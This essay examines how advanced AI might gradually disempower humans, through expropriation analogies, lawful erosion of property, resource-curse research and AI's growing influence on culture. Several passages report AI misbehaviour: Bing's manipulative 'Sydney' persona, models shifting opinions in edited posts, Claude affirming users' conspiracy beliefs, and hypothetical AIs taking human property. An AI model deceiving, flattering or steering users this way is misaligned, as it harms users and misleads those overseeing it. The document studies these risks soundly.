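Assadi contrasts two American policies towards the Cherokee, who lived in Georgia and the neighbouring states. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to give up hunting for modern farming, which he thought would let them live on far less land. Assadi told Filan that they might have needed 10% of it. The United States would give them ploughs, training and recognised borders in return for the rest, in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Andrew Jackson broke the deals and removed the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was irrational even for a selfish government, because tribes further west learned that they couldn't trust the United States and fought harder.

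Jefferson's policy is meant to be the good outcome, yet the Cherokee would have lost nine tenths of their land under it. Assadi calls the policy economically rational but doesn't say it was just. If AIs treated humans the same way, people would keep legal title to only a small share of their property, and a forecaster who counted only total expropriations would record this as a success.

Jackson's removal of the Cherokee is a more direct test of whether taking one group's property makes others fear they will be next. The Cherokee had done much of what Assadi recommends to humans and AIs. They had adopted American farming and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favor. Georgia still gave their land to its white citizens by lottery. These citizens don't seem to have thought their own farms were at risk, because everyone understood that race decided who could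 lose land. Property among white Americans stayed secure, and the American economy kept growing. Other tribes did learn from this, as Assadi says, but they were too weak to make the United States regret the policy for long.

Filan drew another worry from this case. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of ever trying to seize human property, but once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs that decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. The United States was strong enough to do so but lacked the will, because most of its voters gained from the theft or didn't mind it.

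#### Tasmania

Assadi regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation was profitable. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had gradually lost many technologies. Settlers killed most of the Tasmanians in the early 19th century, and the authorities moved the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died. Descendants live in Tasmania today, though Assadi and others dispute how many.

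Assadi attributes the outcome to the size of the gap between the two peoples, the lack of any shared property law, and the absence of Tasmanian authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. The last point is doubtful, because from 1830 the colonial government employed George Augustus Robinson to talk to the Tasmanians. He persuaded many of those who were left to go with him, but negotiating didn't save them.

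The other two differences are real, since humans and AIs would begin in one economy and under one set of laws. But Filan pointed out that the gap in ability would presumably become just as large eventually. Assadi agreed, but he expects the shared history to matter more by then. No group has ever lived under the same law as another while falling that far behind it, so we can't tell from the Tasmanian case whether he is right.

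#### Mexico and India

Patel's examples were the Spanish conquest and the East India Company. Assadi told Filan that conquerors like these rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the rulers of Hyderabad in India kept their land throughout British rule, losing it only in 1948.

This is good evidence that the strong don't always take everything from the weak, but weaker evidence that they spare people they have no use for. Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made the country easier to run. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the northern Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead. In both cases the conquerors spared people because they were useful, which fits Salib and Goldstein's argument better than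 Assadi's.

The later history of the Indian princes is closer to the case of people with nothing to sell but old titles. When the princes gave up their states around 1948, India's new constitution guaranteed them annual payments. By then they were rentiers, and the government had little need of them. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and stopped the payments. Ending them was almost exactly what Assadi says the other 49 states would never do to Alaska, and India still kept its system of private property.

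### Losing property without anyone breaking the law

Critics' strongest objection to the property argument is that owners can lose assets while property in general remains secure. The princes lost their income by a vote, and owners lose assets all the time through taxes, zoning, inflation and changes in company law. Assadi himself observes that property law has differed greatly between ancient Rome, Song China and modern America, and that property is extremely secure in the Nordic countries despite high taxes. AIs could therefore respect property rights scrupulously and still leave humans with very little property.

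Land is a good example because humans could protect themselves best by owning it. As the previous section explained, natural resources earn about 5% of world income. If humans owned all of them and the state taxed the rent at 90%, they would keep only 0.5% of world income. The tax would apply to AI landowners too, but AIs that lived mainly on profits from computing would lose little, and might welcome it if it replaced a tax on chips. Many economists already favour heavy taxes on land because such taxes discourage little useful activity.

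Zoning can achieve something similar without a tax. A city can wipe out most of a house's value without seizing it, by letting server farms surround the neighbourhood or by stopping residents from building anything on their plots. Inflation hurts people who hold cash or fixed pensions. At 10% a year, a fixed payment buys only about 15% as much after 20 years, while AIs that held shares and machines would lose nothing. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell their farmland at prices it had fixed in 1945, and inflation soon made the payment almost worthless. Tenants got the land, and Japan went on to one of the fastest economic booms in history. Few people regret that reform, so even a fair-minded legislature can decide that people who live on rent have too much.

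Company law can let directors dilute shareholders' stakes. Suppose humans own 30 of a company's 100 shares. If the law lets AI directors issue 200 new shares to AI managers as pay, the humans' 30 shares become a tenth of the company. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers automated businesses that keep running after everyone has lost track of who owns them. He proposes giving such a business to whoever first gains control of it, so that somebody improves it and pays its taxes, and he expects ownership in general to become "increasingly provisional". Such a rule may well be efficient, but it would also favour whoever is quickest at finding and taking over software.

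Each of these changes could be small. If such rules reduced the human share by 3% of its previous level each year, a share of 10% would fall to about 2% in 50 years. Owners would have no obvious moment to resist, and many would be growing richer in absolute terms.

Assadi's argument covers some of this, because an AI that expects to retire has reason to oppose any heavy tax on those who no longer work. Human rentiers would therefore have AI rentiers as allies. But these allies would defend the kinds of property they held themselves. They might fight hard against a tax on computing companies and not care about one on farmland or houses. AIs' fear of losing their own property next would protect humans best against a law that explicitly singles out humans, and a sensible legislature would rarely write such a law.

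Erdil's argument covers even less, because it depends on the gain being small compared with the losses from a war, and a tax involves no war. If AIs can get most of the humans' 1% by an ordinary vote, even a small gain would make that worthwhile. They might still refrain out of kindness, or because humans had enough votes to stop them, but those protections are different from the one Erdil offers.

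When Filan asked whether AIs might take part of what humans own, Assadi didn't deny it. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose property in them, which he thinks is very different from the extinction he set out to argue against. He is right, but this means someone can accept his whole argument and still expect humans to lose most of their wealth.

Lawful redistribution could also favour humans. Patel wants AIs to accept existing law partly so that governments can tax them and pay everyone a basic income. But a state strong enough to do this is also strong enough to tax humans for the benefit of AIs, and the property argument doesn't show which would happen.

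### Comfort or influence

Suppose none of this happens and humans keep everything they own. Assadi told Filan that AIs will still come to control most property, more or less whatever people do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. In that scenario, humans would resemble the ice-cream seller, who keeps his cart and can buy whatever Amazon sells but has no say in what Amazon does next. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* describes humanity living well as a rentier class and calls this perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective, though it expresses doubt that this would happen by default.

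Under British rule, the Nizam of Hyderabad was reputed to be the richest man in the world. He could have almost any luxury, but Britain controlled his defence and foreign policy. His wealth was safe as long as the British were there, but it gave him very little power over them.

Wealth brings influence when it controls something that others can't easily replace. If humans held 1% of the shares in every company, they would lose every contested vote. With the same wealth, they could instead hold bare majorities in companies worth almost 2% of the economy, perhaps choosing those that ran power grids or made a vital part for computer chips. They could then demand a hearing by threatening to withhold supplies.

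Controlling the grid would also make humans a better target. Taking an ordinary 1% of wealth from humans would add only about 1% to what AIs have, but taking the grid would remove a threat to everything AIs own. Erdil's argument that human property would be safe is therefore strongest when that property gives humans no leverage.

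## Would governments still answer to citizens they do not need?

People who live off income from property need a government that enforces their property rights, and people who live on public payments need one that keeps paying. In a democracy, both groups can vote out a government that fails them. But every democracy so far has also needed its citizens' taxes, work and obedience, so nobody knows how well the vote alone would protect people.

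### What states need people for

Kulveit and colleagues name three things that states get from people and might one day get from AI: tax revenue, soldiers and police who enforce the government's will, and officials who make and apply the law.

Taxes are the easiest to measure. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income tax and payroll tax brought in about 84% of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax brought in about 11%. A government with a budget like that loses money when its people are ill, badly taught or out of work. Under broad automation, most taxable income would be company profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could collect by taxing work:

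maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people cut their taxable work when the tax rises. If ε is 1 (an invented value), the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, 9% when it is 90%, and 1% when it is 99%.

Citizens would still pay sales taxes, but if they were spending money from the state, the state would only be getting its own money back. Governments today also rely on millions of people paying taxes more or less willingly. A government funded by the profits of a few dozen AI companies could ignore a taxpayers' revolt. The legislature would still vote on the budget, but that protects citizens only if legislators still answer to them.

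Governments also have to keep their soldiers and police loyal, which makes them careful about how they treat the families and towns that soldiers come from. And soldiers can refuse an order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and found other commanders who would send their troops in. A single refusal may achieve little, but a government can't be sure beforehand how many soldiers will refuse.

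Suppose 40 officers must relay an order to fire on a crowd, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 obey is about 13%. If autonomous weapons need only two operators, the chance that both obey is about 90%. Real officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, but a government with autonomous weapons still has far fewer people to persuade. A legislature could keep some human control by requiring people from several institutions to approve any use of force inside the country, though a handful of people would then hold a veto that thousands share today.

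Officials have a less visible kind of power, because laws leave many decisions to the people who apply them. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for overpayments. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so people who had worked for only part of the year appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. Without those checks, the agency sent unlawful debt notices to several hundred thousand people, until legal challenges led the government to end the scheme and repay the money.

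In Australia, the courts were the remaining human check. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that courts and oversight boards would also weaken if AIs drafted the laws, interpreted them, and helped people review other AIs' decisions. Politicians could still make every final decision while understanding little of what they were deciding.

Governments would still have legitimate reasons to automate. AI administrators might be cheaper and more consistent than people, and they would probably not take bribes or build their own power base. Citizens might see less crime and better public services, and welcome both. But AI administrators that follow every order would also carry out bad ones.

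### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call a country that lives on oil or mineral income a rentier state, and use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of such countries to be poorer or worse governed than expected. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could have the same effect on every country that adopts it.

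Drago and Laine claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or revolting. The financial reason is a form of implicit alignment, and they think it explains even why technology companies do their programmers' laundry. If AI did the same work more cheaply, companies would stop hiring, and the state would get its revenue from AI companies and their business customers. Money spent on people would no longer earn a return, so governments and companies would put it into data centres and power stations. People without wages would then have little to bargain with, and may have to rely on charity.

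In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that a state with no reason to fund schools won't pay teachers, even if parents will always want human ones, as is commonly claimed. They also expect AI to be worse for citizens than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and it has a reason to educate them for when the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs too, and because it wouldn't run out, the state wouldn't have that reason to educate people.

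They suggest watching where governments get their money, but the source of a government's revenue is a poor warning sign by itself. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They report that oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and that mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like these. But Norway and Congo have almost the same figure, even though Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world and nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

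Autocracies differ just as much. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of movements that wanted to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers spent oil money on welfare to win people over.

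Oman's rulers paid for clinics without needing healthy taxpayers, which is a problem for the first half of the incentive argument and suggests that the second half, about who can threaten the powerful, is more important. Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt have worked, but doubt they would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They add that a ruler who has bought off the public can always go back to repression.

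The economist Carvalho makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He thinks advanced countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. Once elites no longer depended on other people's work, they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. If these accounts of welfare are right, automating the police may harm citizens more than automating their jobs.

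### What studies of oil states have found

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was an early statistical test of the oil claim. Ross followed 113 states from 1971 to 1997, measuring their fuel exports as a share of GDP and scoring their governments from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. This fits the idea that a government's need for workers matters, because farming employs far more people for the same income.

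Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested whether oil does its harm by letting governments avoid taxing people. When he controlled for the share of each government's revenue that came from taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Low taxation may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it. His measure also combined company taxes with personal ones. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have counted as taxing heavily, so we can learn little from his result about whether it matters who pays.

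More basically, oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons other than oil, such as their history. Researchers can account for this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) examined this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. With country fixed effects, they found no evidence that oil or minerals had made countries less democratic over the long run. They also looked separately at 53 states that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered from a resource curse.

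Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and got a different answer for recent decades. Most of the years since 1800 can't be used to test oil's effect, because even in 1949 only four countries produced much of it. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 worth per person, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 worth. The 53 resource states did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy.

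Andersen and Ross explain the change by who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the oilfields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and oil began to protect dictators only after the money reached them. If the same holds for AI, the danger to democracy would grow as governments took more of the income, even if they meant to share it with their citizens. But leaving the money with the companies has its own risk. Workers would have lost the power to call a national strike, and Carvalho warns that AI companies could do the equivalent by denying a whole country access to systems it relies on.

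Other research suggests that people in oil states can become materially better off even as politics gets worse. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not previously been rich in resources. Average income and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. This pattern contradicts Drago and Laine's prediction that rulers will stop investing in people, but it is quite close to relative disempowerment.

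Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report that results differ a lot between regions and that there is substantial evidence against any political curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. It seems likely that oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

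### Do strong institutions survive a windfall?

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable, independent democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It put its oil money into a public fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

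One country's result could be due to chance, but Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, found a similar pattern across 12 countries with oil windfalls. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had looked similar beforehand but had no such windfall. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than the mix they were compared with, though those that were already highly democratic did not.

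This is encouraging for people in established democracies, who would have elections, courts and newspapers in place before any AI windfall arrived. It is much less encouraging for people in autocracies, where AI income could help the current rulers stay in power permanently.

Norway's government also still needed its citizens' taxes and labour. In 1995 fuel exports were 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and taxes on ordinary work and business continued to pay for most of the government. Oil gave the state extra money but didn't replace its human soldiers and civil servants. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large new source of revenue, but not whether they would survive if the state needed nobody's labour.

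Pensioners are a better test of whether votes protect people who do not work. In the 2020 US election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%. They suspended the link to wages for one year after the pandemic, but governments led by both main parties have otherwise kept the promise, though it is expensive and pensioners could not go on strike to defend it.

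Full automation might strengthen voters of this kind. Pensioners today compete with working people, who pay the taxes and also vote. If nobody worked, nearly every voter would live on dividends or public payments, and a party that proposed to cut that income would lose far more votes than it gained. The companies that paid the taxes might object, but they would have no votes unless the law let AIs vote.

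Pensioners' votes count because officials report the true result and soldiers obey the winner. Today, a president who lost an election and tried to stay in office would have to persuade thousands of people to help him, and many would refuse. If software ran the ministries and the army, he might need only the people who controlled it. The vote can probably protect citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs, but it is much less clear that it can protect them once the state can also do without human soldiers and officials.

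### What the history of taxation supports

Kulveit and his co-authors draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who in 1990 described how European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. War required money and men. Rulers who could not seize these had to bargain for them, and the people they bargained with won assemblies, courts and rights in return. In 1640, for example, Charles I of England ran out of money to fight the Scots and had to recall Parliament, which used the opportunity to limit his power.

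This supports the claim that a state's need for resources can give people influence over it. But a ruler who needs people can also coerce them. Russia's tsars needed taxes and soldiers as much as western European kings did, and got them largely by binding peasants to landlords who controlled them. Taxation hasn't reliably brought representation elsewhere either. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand a say in how the government spent them. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

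European rulers also bargained mainly with people who had something worth taking, such as nobles and merchants. Most working men in England could not vote until the late 19th century, long after Parliament had won control over taxes. Tilly's account implies that if future governments get their money from AI companies, they will bargain with those companies, which is a reason for ordinary citizens to worry.

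His account gives weaker support to the claim that people would lose their existing rights once the state stopped needing them. It explains how people won those rights, but an institution may survive after the conditions that created it are gone. British governments kept Parliament after they stopped depending on a few landowners for money. But they have always depended on taxpayers of some kind, so this history doesn't include the case that matters most here, a government that no longer needs them.

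### Taxing AI by the token

If wages shrink, governments will need another source of revenue just to maintain their current spending. Irwin and his co-authors propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already bill customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

The company running the computers would check the amount due. It would first test from the outside whether the AI company had reported its token count honestly. If that didn't work, it would charge a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. Each family of models would have its own rate, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI rather than where the computers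 are, so a poor country with no data centres would still get revenue.

Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a subject for research and note that it could slow innovation, that countries with powerful AI industries could block it, and that some users could avoid it by running models on their own machines. They think a tax on FLOPs, the individual calculations a computer makes, would be just as easy to audit but riskier for innovation.

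The proposed token tax would apply only to final consumption, to protect investment. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would not, because its use of AI is a business cost. The tax would therefore do little to slow the replacement of workers, and it would miss sales between automated companies. US income and payroll taxes raise roughly $4 trillion a year. A 10% token tax could replace them only if people spent $40 trillion a year on AI services, which is more than the whole US economy now produces.

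Even a tax that raised enough would leave the state dependent on AI income, which is the burden-shifting problem described earlier. Irwin and his co-authors themselves warn about rentier states, and want governments to pass such a tax while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. A law passed early might well outlast the conditions that produced it, as Norway's institutions have so far. But a government that relied on AI companies for revenue would be reluctant to restrict them, just as oil states are reluctant to leave oil in the ground.

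One way to reduce this risk is to pay the money directly to citizens, so that it never becomes ordinary government revenue. Alaska has done something similar since 1982, paying every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. A token dividend would need stronger legal protection, and citizens would still depend on courts and officials to enforce it.

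Leaving AI income untaxed would hardly be safer. If wages collapsed, citizens would be poor, the state would lack the money to help them, and the companies would have the income and the political influence it can buy. The token tax would solve the state's revenue problem, and might give voters time to solve the problem of control while they still have other kinds of leverage.

### Political leverage in 2026

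Citizens currently have a good deal of influence over their governments. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups when they hire, promote or dismiss people, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. Legislators passed the law even though it costs employers money, so AI's usefulness to business does not automatically override workers' interests.

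But legislators passed it in 2024, when nearly all voters worked or had worked and the state's employers needed their labour. It also protects people only as employees and job applicants. An Illinois company may still replace its entire staff with AI, and someone who will never have another job gains nothing from a fair hiring process. National politics may weaken such laws sooner than automation does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

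AI companies and their investors have put large sums into the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

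These donors evidently believe that elections still decide how governments treat AI, since they would otherwise have little reason to spend so much on them. The AI industry is already paying for arguments on both sides of how to regulate it, while most of the voters it is trying to persuade still have jobs. The spending doesn't show that money wins elections, because voters can reject the better-funded candidate.

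## Would people still shape their own culture?

Voters can reject a well-funded candidate only if they still form their own opinions, and people get many of their opinions from the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture. They argue that humans could lose their influence over all of it, even if nobody sets out to manipulate them.

### Why ideas have needed people

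The argument borrows from evolution. An idea spreads when people adopt it and pass it on, and dies out when they stop. Some ideas spread because they help people, as recipes and money do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by force. Both kinds have needed living people to believe in them, which has limited how harmful an idea could become. A community with ruinous beliefs tended to lose out to its neighbours, and its beliefs disappeared with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-19th century. They had to rely on converts and adopted children, and only a handful remain.

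The limit has never been tight. Nazism, for example, killed millions of people before other countries destroyed it. Kulveit and his co-authors think AIs could loosen the limit further, because they could create ideas, select them and pass them on even if no human believed them. An ideology hostile to humans could then outlast its human followers. This would endanger people mainly if the AIs that spread the ideology also acted on it and had the resources to do so. The argument about culture therefore depends partly on the argument about the economy.

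"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that AI will change who produces culture, which ideas spread, and how fast culture changes. AIs already write songs and stories cheaply, and can offer more patience and affection than most people get from other humans. As more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid it may find it hard to take part, just as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

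AIs would also influence which ideas survive, perhaps favouring those they can easily understand and repeat. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would start to behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. However, humans were still deciding what spread at that stage. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress it.

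AIs could speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam email, a defence that Kulveit and colleagues call a cultural "antibody". AIs might try thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory before people learned to recognise the first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares one possible future for human culture to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art and reach a wider audience, yet their cultures remain marginal in the wider society. Human culture might likewise flourish while having little influence on the world around it. The comparison is less useful for explaining how this would happen, because Indigenous peoples lost their influence largely through conquest, disease and government schools that punished children for speaking their own languages. Their history therefore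 doesn't show that a culture can become marginal peacefully.

### How far AI has entered culture

AI already produces a good deal of what is on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

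AI text was most common on obscure sites. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, but on only 11.6% of pages on the most connected, such as Harvard's and the Financial Times's. The study counts pages rather than readers, so AI's share of what people read may be smaller. A business owner who uses AI to edit a price list also loses little influence over culture. The figures are better evidence that AIs increasingly learn from one another, because language models get most of their training text from the web.

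There is also some evidence about which texts AIs prefer. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, had language models choose between texts by humans and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the AI versions when the texts were about products or research papers. A reanalysis of the results, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no sign that models preferred their own writing to that of other models. A shared preference matters more for culture than if each model preferred its own writing, because it pushes in the same direction whichever model chooses. But the models tested are old, and they may have preferred the AI texts partly because those texts were clearer.

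People also pick up habits from AI. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted conversation in more than 800,000 podcast episodes. They looked at words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, and predicted how often people would have said them without ChatGPT, based on other words that had followed similar trends before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the predicted level, then fell to 15% below it. The fall may be a cultural antibody, since it began around the time that people came to see the word as a sign of AI writing, but newer models also use the word less. "Meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than predicted.

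In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used certain words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Saying "mug" is harmless, but the result shows that people can adopt an AI's habits after one short conversation.

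#### From edited posts to group opinion

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts about contested topics while preserving what the writer meant. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted them in the same direction, so competition between companies might not cancel the effect.

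The researchers then modelled what happens when people respond to one another's edited posts. In a simplified version where everyone starts with the same opinion, it changes like this:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × opinion in others' edited posts

Here λ measures how stubborn people are. Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), λ is 0.2, and the AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 1. The first edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.525. But people adjust to the edited posts, the AI edits what they write next, and opinion eventually settles at about 0.58, more than three times the shift from the first edit.

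These numbers are invented, and the researchers tested their model in simulations without measuring how real users' opinions changed. Still, the model shows how a bias too small to notice could matter if one AI edited everyone's posts. The researchers also tested instructions that the social network X had published for its AI, Grok, to follow when explaining users' posts. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to a single guideline from X. In that case the company that writes the instructions has the influence, so people lose it to other people rather than to AIs.

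### AI against expert persuaders

AIs can also change people's opinions in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted the ratings, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many more points AI shifted them.

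| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

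The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

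In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might be pushed in the same direction repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

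Persuasive AI need not weaken human influence. Small charities could use it to compete with rich ones, and rival campaigns with equally good AI might largely cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Ordinary citizens would then have less say than those companies, even if every campaign could buy the same AI.

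### Harm in private conversations

Most people who talk to a chatbot are asking for help, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them of anything. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two of Kulveit's co-authors on the 2025 paper, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

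Severe cases were rare. The most common type was distorted belief, which the model found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that they were the target of a conspiracy. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

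These ratings measure the potential for harm. Evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

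The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from a change in Claude or in who was giving ratings.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Those who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, while those who showed regret about their actions gave much lower ones. This is a problem for companies that train models on user ratings, because users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

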